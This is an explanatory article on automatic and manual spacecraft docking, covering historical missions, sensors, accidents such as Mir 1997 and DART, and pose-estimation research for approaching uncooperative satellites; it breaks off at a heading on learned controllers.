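A single ground station can see a spacecraft 405 kilometres up for at most about ten minutes of each 93-minute orbit. Relay satellites can fill most of the gaps, but they cost money, and the link can still fail. Comellini and colleagues point out that a chaser unable to abort by itself would need continuous contact during the far approach. They want ground contact during the last part of the approach and the capture, but they require the chaser to be able to abort without a command inside the keep-out zone.

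Even with a perfect link, people have little time to react. A thruster that jams open and accelerates the chaser at 1 centimetre per second every second will move it half a metre in ten seconds and 18 metres in a minute. If a controller took ten seconds to notice and respond, the chaser would already be well outside the docking limits.

Near the Moon, a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to make the round trip to Earth. Petersen and colleagues add that spacecraft there have no satellite navigation and fewer chances to communicate. At Mars, the round trip takes between about 6 and 45 minutes. A chaser there closing at 0.1 metres per second covers 100 metres in less than 17 minutes, so it could dock or crash before the first picture of its final approach reached Earth.

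## Docking with a space station or a crewed ship

A space station is a cooperative target because it holds itself steady, carries reflectors or radio equipment that a visiting ship can take measurements from, and has a docking port. On 19 September 2026, a Russian Progress cargo ship circled the International Space Station to a port facing away from the Earth and docked automatically. Two cosmonauts sat ready at remote controls inside the station but did not need them, according to Spaceflight Now's *Russian Progress cargo ship arrives at International Space Station* (2026). In March, a cosmonaut had to steer an earlier Progress in by hand because one of its antennas had jammed.

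### Soviet automation and American pilots

The first automatic docking, by Cosmos 186 and 188 in October 1967, relied on a radio system called Igla. RIPI, the Russian institute that developed it, says the craft closed the last 24 kilometres in 54 minutes. They docked outside the range of Soviet radio stations, so controllers could not have steered them. The latches caught, but the craft did not pull fully together, and their electrical connectors did not join.

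American crews were docking by hand at the time. *Computing in the Soviet Space Program* traces the difference partly to the engineers' backgrounds. Soviet designers came from rocketry, where nobody is aboard, and knew automatic control best. The designers of NASA's Gemini capsule gave priority to the pilot, whose skill could make up for unreliable equipment. American astronauts also saw automation as a threat to their profession, as *Technological determinism goes aloft* describes.

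Gemini 8 showed the value of having a pilot. About half an hour after Neil Armstrong docked it in March 1966, one of its thrusters got stuck firing and set the joined craft spinning. Armstrong undocked, which made the spin faster because the faulty thruster was on his capsule. He stopped the spin by shutting down the main thrusters and using a separate set meant for re-entry.

Some Soviet officials envied the American approach. Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that designers had "over-automated" their spacecraft. Gerovitch reports that Kamanin thought this had put the Soyuz two or three years behind and perhaps lost the country the race to the Moon. Kamanin was not neutral, since his cosmonauts wanted more to do. In October 1968, one of them, Georgy Beregovoi, tried to dock Soyuz 3 by hand after the automatic system had brought it to within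 about 200 metres of an uncrewed craft. He took over in darkness, with his ship upside down relative to the target, and used so much propellant that he had to abandon the docking.

Igla failures also kept Soyuz 15 from docking in 1974 and Soyuz 23 in 1976, and neither crew had enough propellant left to dock by hand. But from 1978 automatic docking let the Soviet Union supply its stations with uncrewed Progress ships, and the United States had no equivalent for more than thirty years.

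### How Kurs guides a ship in

Kurs replaced Igla in 1986 and still guides Progress and the crewed Soyuz. Like Igla, it compares the strength of a radio signal at several antennas, as Hinman and Bushman of NASA explain in *Soviet automated rendezvous and docking system overview*. If an antenna pointing slightly left of the ship's nose picks up a stronger signal than one pointing slightly right, the station is to the left. This is similar to how an aircraft compares the two tones of an airport's localizer beam.

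Kurs also measures distance by radio ranging, and closing speed from the change in the signal's frequency. With a 3-gigahertz signal, closing at 0.1 metres per second shifts the frequency by one hertz, which is small but measurable.

With Igla, the station had to keep turning to face the approaching ship. That wastes propellant on a small station and is impractical on a large one. Kurs lets the station stay still while the ship flies around to the correct port.

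NASA counts the Progress that arrived in March 2026 as the 94th sent to the International Space Station. Three were lost during or just after launch, and the other 91 all docked. Some of those 91 needed a second attempt or a cosmonaut's help, so the record overstates how well Kurs works alone.

In August 2019, a faulty amplifier on the station's side of the docking link kept an uncrewed Soyuz from locking on to its port, and the ship backed away. Cosmonauts could not steer it in remotely because Soyuz, which usually has a crew to fly it, does not normally carry the remote-control equipment that Progress has. Instead, they flew another Soyuz by hand from one port to another, which freed a port with working equipment. The uncrewed ship docked there automatically three days after its first attempt.

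### Lasers, cameras and newer ships

Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) docked at the same Russian end of the station but did not need Kurs to steer. It used satellite navigation until it was about 250 metres away, then relied on lasers and on reflectors around the port. A second laser instrument checked the first, and a separate computer could order an escape if the main ones went wrong. The station's crew could tell the ATV to hold, retreat or abort, but could not steer it.

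ESA had the first ATV demonstrate these responses in orbit. In March 2008 it performed a practice escape, and two days later it came within 11 metres of the station and retreated on command. It docked on 3 April, and the other four ATVs also docked successfully.

SpaceX's Dragon has docked automatically since March 2019, using lidar and cameras for the final approach. Astronauts aboard the crewed version can fly it with a touchscreen. Doug Hurley did so briefly on its first crewed flight, in 2020, then let the spacecraft dock automatically. On the cargo version, the station's crew can command the spacecraft to hold or retreat.

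No Dragon of this type is known to have reached the station and failed to dock, though people have sometimes had to help. In March 2023, a crewed Dragon waited about 20 metres from the station because a sensor for one of its docking hooks gave a wrong reading. Nobody had to steer the spacecraft, but engineers on the ground had to confirm that the hook was fine and send software that ignored the sensor.

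China tested automatic docking with an uncrewed Shenzhou in November 2011. On its first crewed docking flight the following June, the crew of Shenzhou 9 docked once automatically and once by hand. The ships combine satellite navigation, radar, lidar and cameras. In January 2022, astronauts aboard the Tiangong station tested steering a Tianzhou cargo ship by remote control. No failed Chinese docking is publicly known, though China publishes less about faults than NASA does.

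India became the fourth country to dock spacecraft in orbit when it joined the two SpaDeX satellites, which weigh about 220 kilograms each. Controllers postponed an attempt in early January 2025 because the satellites were drifting more than expected. The satellites docked on 16 January after pausing 3 metres apart so controllers could check them. They separated in March and docked again on 20 April, covering the last 15 metres without pausing.

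| Spacecraft | Main sensors close to the port | Who can intervene | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Kurs radio | Station crew can steer it remotely | 91 of 94 reached and docked with the International Space Station by March 2026; the other three were lost at or soon after launch |
| ATV | Lasers and reflectors | Station crew could stop it or send it away | 5 of 5 docked |
| Dragon (since 2019) | Lidar and cameras | Crew aboard can steer; station crew can stop a cargo ship | No failed docking known |
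| Shenzhou and Tianzhou | Radar, lidar and cameras | Crew can steer Shenzhou from aboard and Tianzhou from the station | No failed docking known |
| SpaDeX | Laser rangefinders and cameras | Ground controllers | 2 of 2 dockings |

### Why an arm caught the first Dragons

The first version of Dragon could not dock. From 2012 to 2020, it flew to a point about 10 metres below the station and held still while an astronaut caught it with the station's robotic arm. Japan's HTV was the first to arrive this way, in 2009, and Cygnus, another American cargo ship, has done so since 2013.

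With this method, called berthing, the ship doesn't have to make the final approach or carry the heavy mechanism that absorbs the contact. A berthing port also has a much bigger opening, about 1.27 metres square. A docking port's opening is about 0.8 metres across, which is too small for the station's equipment racks.

A ship that the station's arm will catch still has to navigate to within the arm's reach. On the first Dragon flight to the station, the lidar picked up stray reflections from the Japanese laboratory. Controllers backed the ship away and narrowed the lidar's field of view to exclude them. In February 2017, a Dragon's own software found a wrong value in its navigation data about 1.2 kilometres from the station and broke off the approach, and the arm caught the ship the next day.

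Berthing requires someone to operate a robotic arm, and releasing a berthed ship takes time. A crewed capsule therefore can't use berthing, because it has to serve as a lifeboat.

### Mir, 1997: a test without the radar

The worst docking accident happened under manual control. The Russian station Mir had a remote-control system called TORU. A cosmonaut in the station steered the Progress with two hand controllers while watching a screen that showed the view from the ship's camera. Russia wanted to know whether TORU could replace Kurs, which came from Ukraine and had become expensive after the Soviet Union broke up.

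Progress M-34 had docked automatically in April 1997. On 25 June, the day after it undocked, Vasily Tsibliyev tried to dock it again with TORU. Controllers had switched off the Kurs radar because they suspected it had interfered with the television picture during a failed test in March, so Tsibliyev had no continuous reading of distance or speed. He had to judge both from the size of Mir on his screen, against bright clouds, while his crewmates looked for Progress through the windows with a handheld rangefinder.

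Size on a screen is a poor guide to closing speed. It varies inversely with distance, so it grows each second by the fraction

*closing speed ÷ distance*

At an approach speed of 3 metres per second, the picture grows by only 0.3 per cent a second when the ship is a kilometre away, and by 3 per cent a second at 100 metres. An approach that is far too fast therefore looks almost still until near the end, when the pilot no longer has time to stop. In March 2026 a Progress used its small thrusters to change speed by 5.81 metres per second in 77.4 seconds, according to Zak's *Progress MS-33*. At that rate, a ship moving at 3 metres per second needs 40 seconds and 60 metres to stop.

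M-34 hit Mir's Spektr laboratory at about 3 metres per second, damaging a solar panel and puncturing the hull. The three people aboard disconnected the cables running through the hatchway and sealed off the laboratory. They survived, but the station lost much of its electricity.

Tsibliyev was replacing a working automatic system, and the test had removed measurements that both he and the computer needed, so the accident was not simply a failure of manual backup. Manual docking can work with little help from the target. In 1985 Vladimir Dzhanibekov docked a Soyuz by hand with the Salyut 7 station, which had lost all power. But he was aboard the approaching ship, with a window and a rangefinder he could point at the station.

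### Progress ships that needed a pilot

The International Space Station also has TORU, and cosmonauts train to use it. *Если автоматика подведёт* (Jin, 2026) describes an examination in August 2026 in which two cosmonauts each flew four simulated approaches to different ports, in light and shadow, while instructors introduced faults.

In February 2021, cosmonaut Sergey Ryzhikov took manual control of a Progress freighter when its automatic system ran into trouble moments before docking (Clark, 2021, *Progress freighter docks with space station to help discard Russian module*). The caption to NASA's *Cosmonauts Sergey Ryzhikov and Alexey Zubritsky monitor the arrival* (2025) still describes the need for manual control as "unlikely".

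The next known case was Progress MS-33, launched on 22 March 2026. One of its two Kurs antennas failed to unfold after launch, and controllers could not free it. They had two days to plan, and they split the approach, leaving most of the flying to the ship's computer. Zak's timeline lists six burns between about 495 kilometres and 600 metres from the station, which changed the ship's speed by a total of 91 metres per second. The ship then flew round to the port and held its position about 200 metres away.

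Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, who had already tested the remote controls, took over at about 16:25 Moscow time and waited roughly four minutes for permission to go on. Controllers cancelled a planned stop at 30 metres and ordered a short one at 3 metres. The ship made contact at 16:40:47. It averaged about 0.3 metres per second over the 200 metres, a tenth of the speed at which M-34 hit Mir. NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026) confirms that he flew the docking from inside the station.

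In this case manual backup worked as its designers intended. The fault was in the sensors, the thrusters still worked, and the pilot had a slow, steady ship and plenty of warning. Ryzhikov had far less warning in 2021. Because warning can be that short, someone sits at the controls even when an approach looks routine.

At least two of the 18 Progress ships from February 2021 to March 2026 needed a cosmonaut to take over by remote control. The count starts with one of those failures, which makes the rate look worse than it is, and the automatic system might have succeeded on a second attempt. Even so, cosmonauts have used TORU, the remote-control backup, too often to call it a formality.

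A backup system can also disrupt a docking. In July 2010, radio interference in the backup manual control equipment made a Progress abandon its approach and fly past the station. The spacecraft docked automatically two days later.

### Starliner, 2024: when the thrusters stop

Boeing's Starliner capsule normally docks automatically. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams were due to try flying it by hand on the way to the space station. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) says they did so for about an hour on the day of docking.

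During the approach, Starliner's software switched off five of the 28 small thrusters on its service module because they appeared to have failed. All five faced backwards and helped push the ship forward. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes NASA's investigation, which found that Starliner could no longer move towards the station and had poor control of pitch and yaw. It could not dock until some of the thrusters worked again.

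Wilmore kept his hands on the controls while Williams watched the system displays and led him through the steps. She told the USS Constitution Museum that she hardly needed to check the procedures book because she knew this was not a fault they normally had. They worked out what they had lost without stopping to find the cause.

Controllers on the ground then test-fired the failed thrusters one at a time, according to New Space Economy, and recovered four of the five. Wilmore later recalled having to let go of the controls while they did this. With enough thrusters working again, Starliner docked automatically.

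SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists the probable causes of the thruster problems. Some of the oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, had turned to vapour, and Teflon seals had swollen into the valves and restricted the oxidiser's flow. The guidance software also strained the thrusters by firing them frequently. Investigators found that flying by hand had not specifically contributed.

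Starliner had 28 thrusters, but several in the same position were exposed to the same heat and could fail together, which reduced their redundancy. Thrusters had also failed on both of its earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk of further failures without resolving the heat problem.

Wilmore's flying helped hold Starliner steady, but a pilot can only replace a computer's judgement, not lost thrust. The recovery depended on controllers examining the data and deciding that the software had stopped using the thrusters too soon. If Starliner had been uncrewed and in the same state, a station crew steering it by remote control could have done little to help.

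The usual safe response to trouble is to back away, and mission rules called for caution when so many thrusters were lost. But backing away also needs thrusters, and the investigation concluded that retreating for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have made the failures worse and put the crew at greater risk. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the flight rules had been "appropriately challenged". That kind of exception is hard to write into software because someone first has to foresee that the normal escape might be more dangerous than the docking.

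NASA brought Starliner home without its crew in September 2024. In February 2026 it classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the cost. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said no other crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes.

### Artemis II: checking that Orion can fly by hand

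NASA's Orion capsule will have to dock with a lander before astronauts can reach the Moon's surface. Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, had no docking system, so the crew practised on the rocket's used upper stage.

The test took about 70 minutes on the first day, 1 April. After separating, Orion turned itself round to face the stage and stopped about 300 feet (90 metres) away. Victor Glover then took the hand controllers, one for turning the ship and one for moving it in a straight line. The plan, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* (2026), was to approach to about 30 feet, aiming at a two-foot-wide target, and check how precisely Orion responded to small commands. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) reports that he then backed off and repeated the exercise with a second target on the side of the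 stage. Orion flew the departure automatically.

Glover called the ship "very precise" and said it responded quickly in pitch and yaw but very slowly in roll, which is useful to know before a crew has to line up with a docking port. Other crew members flew Orion later in the mission. Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026) explains that NASA wanted to compare full control of movement and rotation with a simpler mode that can save propellant.

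The test was good evidence that a pilot can take over a healthy Orion at close range, but it gave little evidence about a damaged one, because all the thrusters and sensors a pilot would need were working. Orion also never touched the stage.

### Artemis III: two landers and two ways of steering

The first real docking is planned for Artemis III. As of late October, officials expected the mission to launch in mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA originally meant the mission to land on the Moon, but in February 2026 Isaacman changed it to a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to a later flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026).

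Blue Origin will first launch a test version of its Blue Moon lander, which can wait in orbit for up to 30 days. Orion will follow with four astronauts. It will start in a higher orbit, then move down and dock at a port on the lander's side, beside the crew cabin. The two craft will stay docked for about two days, and up to two astronauts will enter the lander.

SpaceX will launch its Starship test vehicle later because it cannot last as long in orbit. Orion will dock with it nose to nose for up to two hours, and nobody will enter Starship. NASA plans to test how the joined craft moves and communicates. In both dockings, Orion will be the chaser, the craft that approaches the other.

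After docking, one computer has to steer both craft. If two steered at once, each would treat the other's thruster firings as a disturbance and correct for them. According to NASA, Orion's software will steer when Orion is docked with Blue Moon, but Starship's will steer when Orion is docked with Starship.

Starship is probably better suited than Orion to steer the docked pair. Suppose Orion has a mass of 25 tonnes and the nearly empty Starship 125. Starship is 52 metres long, so the centres of the two craft are perhaps 30 metres apart, and the pair's centre of mass is only 5 metres from Starship's own. If we treat Starship as a uniform rod and Orion as a cylinder 7 metres long and 5 wide, the pair is more than 300 times as hard to start turning in pitch as Orion alone. Software still set for Orion's normal response might register the slower turn as a thruster failure.

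Orion will be attached to the side of the Blue Moon lander, so the lander's centre of mass may not lie straight ahead of Orion. If the two craft have equal mass and the lander's centre of mass is 3 metres off Orion's line of thrust, their combined centre of mass is 1.5 metres off it, and a forward push will also turn them. Orion's software has to account for this and fire other thrusters to cancel the turn.

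Both arrangements will matter on real Moon flights. NASA announced in October 2026 that Starship will meet Orion in Earth orbit and push it to the Moon, while Blue Moon will meet it in lunar orbit, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA*. Astronauts in Orion could then be attached to a much larger ship during an engine burn, with that ship's computer in control. If the joined craft began to spin, undocking would help only if the fault were on Starship. If the fault were on Orion, the capsule would spin faster once free, as Gemini 8 did, so the crew would need to know which ship had the fault before undocking.

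## Approaching a satellite that was not built to be met

A dead satellite or a used rocket stage lacks the reflectors, radio links and steady docking port that help ships reach a space station. It doesn't transmit its position for an approaching spacecraft to compare with its own, it has nothing made to be gripped, and it may be tumbling. The approaching spacecraft therefore has to measure everything with its own sensors, as Banker, Wozniak and colleagues explain in *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026).

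Engineers call such a target uncooperative, but some are harder to approach than others. A working communications satellite with no docking port can still hold itself steady, and its owner can supply drawings, though these may no longer be accurate if the satellite is damaged.

### Finding the target and matching its spin

Ground radar and telescopes give the target's orbit, often to within about a kilometre. The chaser catches up as it would with a station, then searches its camera images for a dot that moves against the stars as predicted. Firing its thrusters changes its view of the target, which helps it work out the distance. Once within a few hundred metres, it can circle the target and photograph every side. The pictures show how the target is spinning, whether anything has broken off and where a gripper could hold it.

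Conings and Mooij (2025), in *Integrated Guidance, Navigation, and Control System Design for Active Debris Removal*, simulated the remaining steps with a dead rocket stage. They expected it to be turning end over end, because internal friction converts any other tumble into this motion within about a year. Their chaser proceeds as follows:

1. It leaves a waiting point behind the stage and moves out to one side of the orbit.
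2. It approaches from that side and stops just outside a keep-out sphere.
3. It starts turning at the same rate as the stage.
4. It moves into line with the part it will grip and circles the stage to stay there.
5. It closes in along that line, inside a cone.

In the simulation, the chaser reached the capture position to within centimetres.

The order of these steps matters because circling uses a lot of propellant. To stay in line with one point on a spinning target, the chaser needs a constant push inwards:

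*acceleration = (spin rate)² × distance*

Suppose the stage turns 3 degrees (0.052 radians) a second, or once every two minutes. To circle with it at 10 metres, the chaser needs 27 newtons of thrust for each tonne of its mass, and ten minutes of circling uses 16 metres per second of velocity change. At 3 metres, ten minutes uses about 5 metres per second. The chaser therefore uses less propellant if it waits on the spin axis, where it only has to rotate on the spot, and starts circling close in. If the stage turned at 10 degrees a second, circling even at 3 metres would take 91 newtons per tonne, so a chaser with small thrusters may be unable to keep up with a fast-spinning target.

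The gripper then has to close before it knocks the target away. If the spin rates of the chaser and target differ by 0.1 degrees a second, a grip point 3 metres from the target's centre slides past the gripper at about 5 millimetres a second. After the grasp, the chaser has to stop the joined craft spinning, although its estimates of the target's mass and balance may be rough.

### Working out the pose from a picture

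The target's pose is its position and orientation relative to the chaser. A lidar can help measure it, but the lidar model used in the MEV-1 docking described below weighs at least 12 kilograms and draws about 71 watts, according to Church and Nikolian (2026) in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*. Many researchers therefore want to use a single camera instead.

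If the chaser has a three-dimensional model of the target, the usual method resembles camera-guided landing. Software crops the image to the target, and a neural network marks chosen points on it, such as the corners of the body and the tips of the antennas. The software then uses geometry to calculate the target's position and orientation from those points.

A single picture of an unknown satellite cannot show its size or distance. A satellite 2 metres wide at 20 metres looks the same as one of the same shape, 1 metre wide, at 10 metres. Francesch Huc and D'Amico (2026), in *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter*, solve this by turning the approaching spacecraft. If the camera sits half a metre from that spacecraft's centre of mass, a 20-degree turn moves the camera 17 centimetres sideways. After the software allows for the turn, a target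 at 10 metres appears to shift by about 1 degree, and one at 20 metres by half as much.

One network compares pairs of pictures to estimate how the view has changed, and a Kalman filter combines these estimates with the laws of orbital motion. In simulated approaches to 11 spacecraft that the network had not seen in training, the median error was 3.7 degrees for orientation and 2.2 per cent of the distance between the spacecraft for relative orbit, although the filter started with a rough estimate of that orbit.

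### Why synthetic pictures mislead

Developers train networks mostly on computer-generated pictures, because nobody has thousands of photographs of a dead satellite in orbit, each labelled with its exact pose. Light in orbit is harsher than in most renderings. There is no air to scatter it, so shadows are black and sunlit metal can glare enough to hide every edge. A network may also learn to rely on details that exist only in the renderings and then fail on a photograph that looks clear enough to a person.

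Researchers can measure this gap with SPEED+, a public dataset from Stanford University and ESA. It has about 60,000 synthetic pictures of a small satellite called Tango and 9,531 photographs of a physical model, some lit to imitate soft light reflected from the Earth and the others to imitate direct sun. Lighting alone can greatly affect accuracy. One network, SPNv2, misjudged the satellite's orientation by an average of 5.6 degrees in soft light and 9.8 in direct sun, even after adjusting itself to the photographs, according to a comparison in *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026).

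Developers can narrow the gap by randomly varying the brightness, noise and blur of the synthetic pictures. Church and Nikolian instead started with a large Meta network already trained on ordinary images, and adapted it using only synthetic pictures of Tango. They report average errors of 1.17 degrees in soft light and 1.56 in direct sun, the lowest they know of on this test. The adaptation was essential, because when they left a smaller version of the network unchanged and trained only the part that marks the points, the error exceeded 30 degrees on 18 per cent of the soft-light photographs and 29 per cent of the sunlit ones.

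Training on synthetic images can therefore work well, at least on this dataset. But SPEED+ shows one satellite of known shape under laboratory lamps, and in the test the network was given the region of each picture to examine. Smaller networks in the study still failed on some photographs that were nearly black or full of glare.

### What the errors mean at 10 metres

SPEED+ scores position errors as a share of the distance. If that share stays the same, Church and Nikolian's best results mean the following at 10 metres:

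| | Soft light | Direct sun |
|---|---|---|
| Average orientation error | 1.17° | 1.56° |
| Average position error | 7 cm | 11 cm |
| Distance off the target's axis caused by the orientation error | 20 cm | 27 cm |
| Pictures more than 30° wrong | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 480 |

The third row applies to a chaser trying to line up with an engine nozzle or a port. If it misjudges the direction the nozzle faces by 1.56 degrees, it will wait 27 centimetres to one side of the true axis. That is acceptable for a waiting point, but the international docking standard allows a sideways offset of only 10 centimetres at contact. This offset shrinks to about 5 centimetres at 2 metres, although by then part of the target may be outside the picture.

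Progress has been quick. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) lists the best results from a competition on the same photographs that ended in 2022. The average position error was 10.5 centimetres in soft light and 6.5 centimetres in direct sun, with orientation errors of 3.2 and 2.7 degrees. The distances in the photographs work out at roughly 6 metres, so the position errors would be about 18 and 11 centimetres at 10 metres. For an unknown target, Francesch Huc and D'Amico's median errors correspond to 22 centimetres in position and 65 centimetres off the axis.

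Church and Nikolian's most accurate version is also slow. It runs three networks on four rotated copies of each picture, which would take about a second and a half on the small computer they tested. In that time, a target spinning at 3 degrees a second turns about 4.5 degrees, three times the average error, so the software has to predict the target's current orientation from an old picture.

### Rejecting bad estimates

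Software can check the marked points against each other before it accepts a pose. In a common method, outlined in *Polarity–Time Interaction and Multi-Level Reliability for Event-Based Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026), the software picks a few points at random, calculates a pose from them and counts how many of the other points fit. It repeats this many times and keeps the pose that fits the most points. Suppose the network marks 11 points and misplaces three. Four points picked at random will all be correct 21 per cent of the time, so 20 tries have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one correct set.

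This check can miss a mirrored pose, in which the software mistakes one side of a nearly symmetrical satellite for the other, because most of the points still fit. A Kalman filter can catch the mistake by using the target's motion. If the target was at 39 degrees a second ago and spins at 3 degrees a second, it should now be at about 42 degrees, so the filter can accept an estimate of 43 and reject one of 222.

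*HAT* (2026) similarly uses motion to choose between several possible poses for each picture. It reduced the average error in every test except one, which used a smaller version of the system on a dataset with fast rotation, where the software can underestimate how far the target has turned between pictures.

Filters reject an occasional bad estimate much better than a persistent one. If the first few estimates are all mirrored, the filter will treat later correct ones as errors. Glare can also last for minutes. Designers therefore have to decide how many measurements the software should reject before it treats its own prediction as possibly wrong, and what it should do then. This went badly wrong on NASA's DART spacecraft.

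### DART and other tests with prepared targets

The early tests of uncrewed docking outside Russia used targets that carried reflectors. Japan's ETS-VII, launched in 1997, split into a chaser and a target. They docked in July 1998 after separating by 2 metres. In August they separated much further, and thruster problems forced the chaser to abandon several attempts before it docked about three weeks later.

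NASA launched DART on 15 April 2005 to approach MUBLCOM, an old communications satellite, within 24 hours and without touching it. Software made every decision, and controllers could not send commands. DART's satellite navigation receiver gave a speed that was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, enough to put the spacecraft's estimated position off by 36 metres in a minute. When the estimate and the measurements differed too much, the software restarted its estimate from the receiver's readings, including the wrong speed. This happened repeatedly, and DART wasted propellant correcting errors that did not exist.

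DART also narrowly missed a waypoint that it had to pass before its precise close-range sensor would take over. It then hit MUBLCOM at about 1.5 metres per second. The collision-avoidance software did not intervene because it used the same faulty position estimate. The collision pushed MUBLCOM into a slightly higher orbit, but the satellite survived. DART's autonomy failed even though its thrusters and computers worked.

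Two years later the American defence research agency DARPA flew Orbital Express, a mission with a servicing craft, ASTRO, and a purpose-built client satellite, NextSat. Francesch Huc and D'Amico classify the mission as cooperative because NextSat had reflectors for ASTRO's camera. Controllers approved each step at first, but later ASTRO ran whole sequences by itself. It docked with NextSat, caught it with an arm, transferred propellant and replaced a battery. In May a computer fault interrupted one test and left the two spacecraft drifting kilometres apart, but controllers reunited them about a week later.

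### Docking with working and dead satellites

Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicles were the first commercial craft to dock with satellites not designed for it. They attach to the nozzle of the satellite's main engine, a part that most large communications satellites have. The vehicle pushes a probe through the nozzle, expands it inside the engine, pulls itself tight against the satellite and then steers both spacecraft.

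Mission Extension Vehicle-1 (MEV-1) docked with the satellite Intelsat 901 in February 2020, a few hundred kilometres above geostationary orbit so that an accident would not endanger other satellites. MEV-2 docked in April 2021 with Intelsat 10-02, which was still in service. The vehicles used cameras and lidar, and their software flew the approach while controllers approved each stage. Both satellites held themselves steady, so these missions did not test the hardest part, which is matching the motion of a tumbling satellite.

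Astroscale's ADRAS-J approached a truly uncooperative target, a Japanese rocket stage about 11 metres long that had been in orbit since 2009. Launched in February 2024 with no means of gripping the stage, ADRAS-J reached 50 metres that May and circled the stage in July. On 30 November, during its last approach, it came within 15 metres before a problem arose with its orientation relative to the stage. It did not complete the approach, but unlike DART, it detected the problem and backed away safely by itself.

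China has gone further, though it has disclosed less. In January 2022, trackers in other countries saw Shijian-21 attach itself to a dead Beidou navigation satellite and tow it well above the geostationary belt. Shijian-25 appeared to join Shijian-21 in mid-2025, probably to refuel it. China has not said how much of either approach human controllers flew, or whether the Beidou satellite was tumbling.

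| Mission | Target | Closest approach | Who flew it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS-VII, 1998–99 | Its own other half, with reflectors | Docked | Software, with controllers watching | Successful after thruster trouble |
| DART, 2005 | Old satellite with reflectors | Collided | Software alone | Failed through navigation errors |
| Orbital Express, 2007 | Purpose-built client | Docked | Software, with fewer approvals as tests went on | Successful after a computer fault |
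| MEV-1 and MEV-2, 2020–21 | Working satellites with no docking port | Docked | Software, with approval at each stage | Successful |
| Shijian-21, 2022 | Dead satellite | Attached | Not disclosed | Towed it away |
| ADRAS-J, 2024 | Dead rocket stage | 15 metres | Software, on approaches planned by controllers | Inspected it; broke off the last approach |
| Shijian-25, 2025 | Shijian-21 | Apparently docked | Not disclosed | Refuelling unconfirmed |

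### Starfish, Impulse and the losses of 2026

Starfish Space, an American company, wants to do such work with small, cheap craft and few sensors. Its first test satellite, Otter Pup, began spinning uncontrollably after deployment in 2023, and the team needed two months to steady it. It never made its planned docking, but in April 2024 it photographed another satellite from about 3 kilometres away, according to Via Satellite's *Starfish's Otter Pup Snaps Photo of D-Orbit Satellite in Space* (2024).

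In 2025 Starfish's software flew a Mira spacecraft belonging to another company, Impulse Space, towards an older Mira, starting about 100 kilometres away. The software processed pictures from a single camera, planned the burns and commanded the thrusters. Impulse Space's *Starfish Space Completes Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity Mission in LEO* (2025) gives the closest distance as about 1,250 metres. Starfish's co-founder Trevor Bennett told GeekWire that the craft needed no commands from operators during the approach and then withdrew by itself.

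This was a good test of the far approach, but not of pose estimation. If the older Mira is 1.5 metres wide and the camera has a focal length of 3,500 pixels, the target spanned only about four pixels at 1,250 metres and would span 525 at 10 metres.

In July 2026 the newer of those two Miras made several passes by a third, starting about 820 metres away and ending about 200 metres away. Impulse Space's *A Family Reunion* (2026) credits the company's own navigation, propulsion and operations teams. It calls the 2025 approach "fully autonomous" but does not say that of the July passes, so the July passes are better evidence of precise manoeuvring than of autonomous flight.

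Starfish's second test satellite, Otter Pup 2, has come much closer to its target, a satellite called ElaraSat. It got within 25 metres, according to *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* (Wall, 2026). It had not yet docked in early November, and no attempt has been publicly reported since.

Otter 24C, Starfish's first full-sized craft, launched on 1 October 2026 for a $15 million NASA mission. NASA planned for it to inspect up to four dead satellites or rocket stages from within hundreds of yards, starting in early 2027, without touching them. Starfish lost contact while still checking the craft's systems. According to MeteoWeb's *Addio al satellite Otter* (2026), the fault-protection software, meant to detect and respond to problems, was wrongly keeping the radio off. Nobody could send a command to turn it back on.

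An automatic system therefore caused the loss, but one that looks after the spacecraft's basic equipment. The mission never tested the software for finding and approaching a target. The loss is therefore little evidence of whether Otter could have inspected a dead satellite, but it clearly shows the danger of letting software turn off the only link through which people can correct it.

Katalyst Space's LINK failed for more ordinary reasons. NASA hired the company to catch the Swift space telescope, which has no fittings for a robotic arm, and raise its decaying orbit. After the launch in July 2026, a thruster valve stopped responding and set LINK spinning, and failed power switches disabled its reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft without using propellant. *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* (Smith, 2026) quotes Katalyst's Kieran Wilson, who largely blamed the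 loss of the wheels for the failure. *LINK spacecraft gets close to NASA's Swift Observatory* (Dinner, 2026) reports that LINK still passed within 12 to 15 kilometres of Swift and unfolded its three arms, but it never tested the final approach or the grasp.

A US Space Force exercise in June 2026 went better. True Anomaly's Jackal found a newly launched satellite, circled it and photographed it in 61 hours. Operators set the goal, and software planned the approach and commanded the manoeuvres, an arrangement the company calls "human command, machine control", according to OKDIARIO's *A private spacecraft chased down another satellite in orbit*. The target was unfamiliar to Jackal, but it was a working spacecraft built for the exercise, not tumbling debris.

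### Learned controllers in orbit

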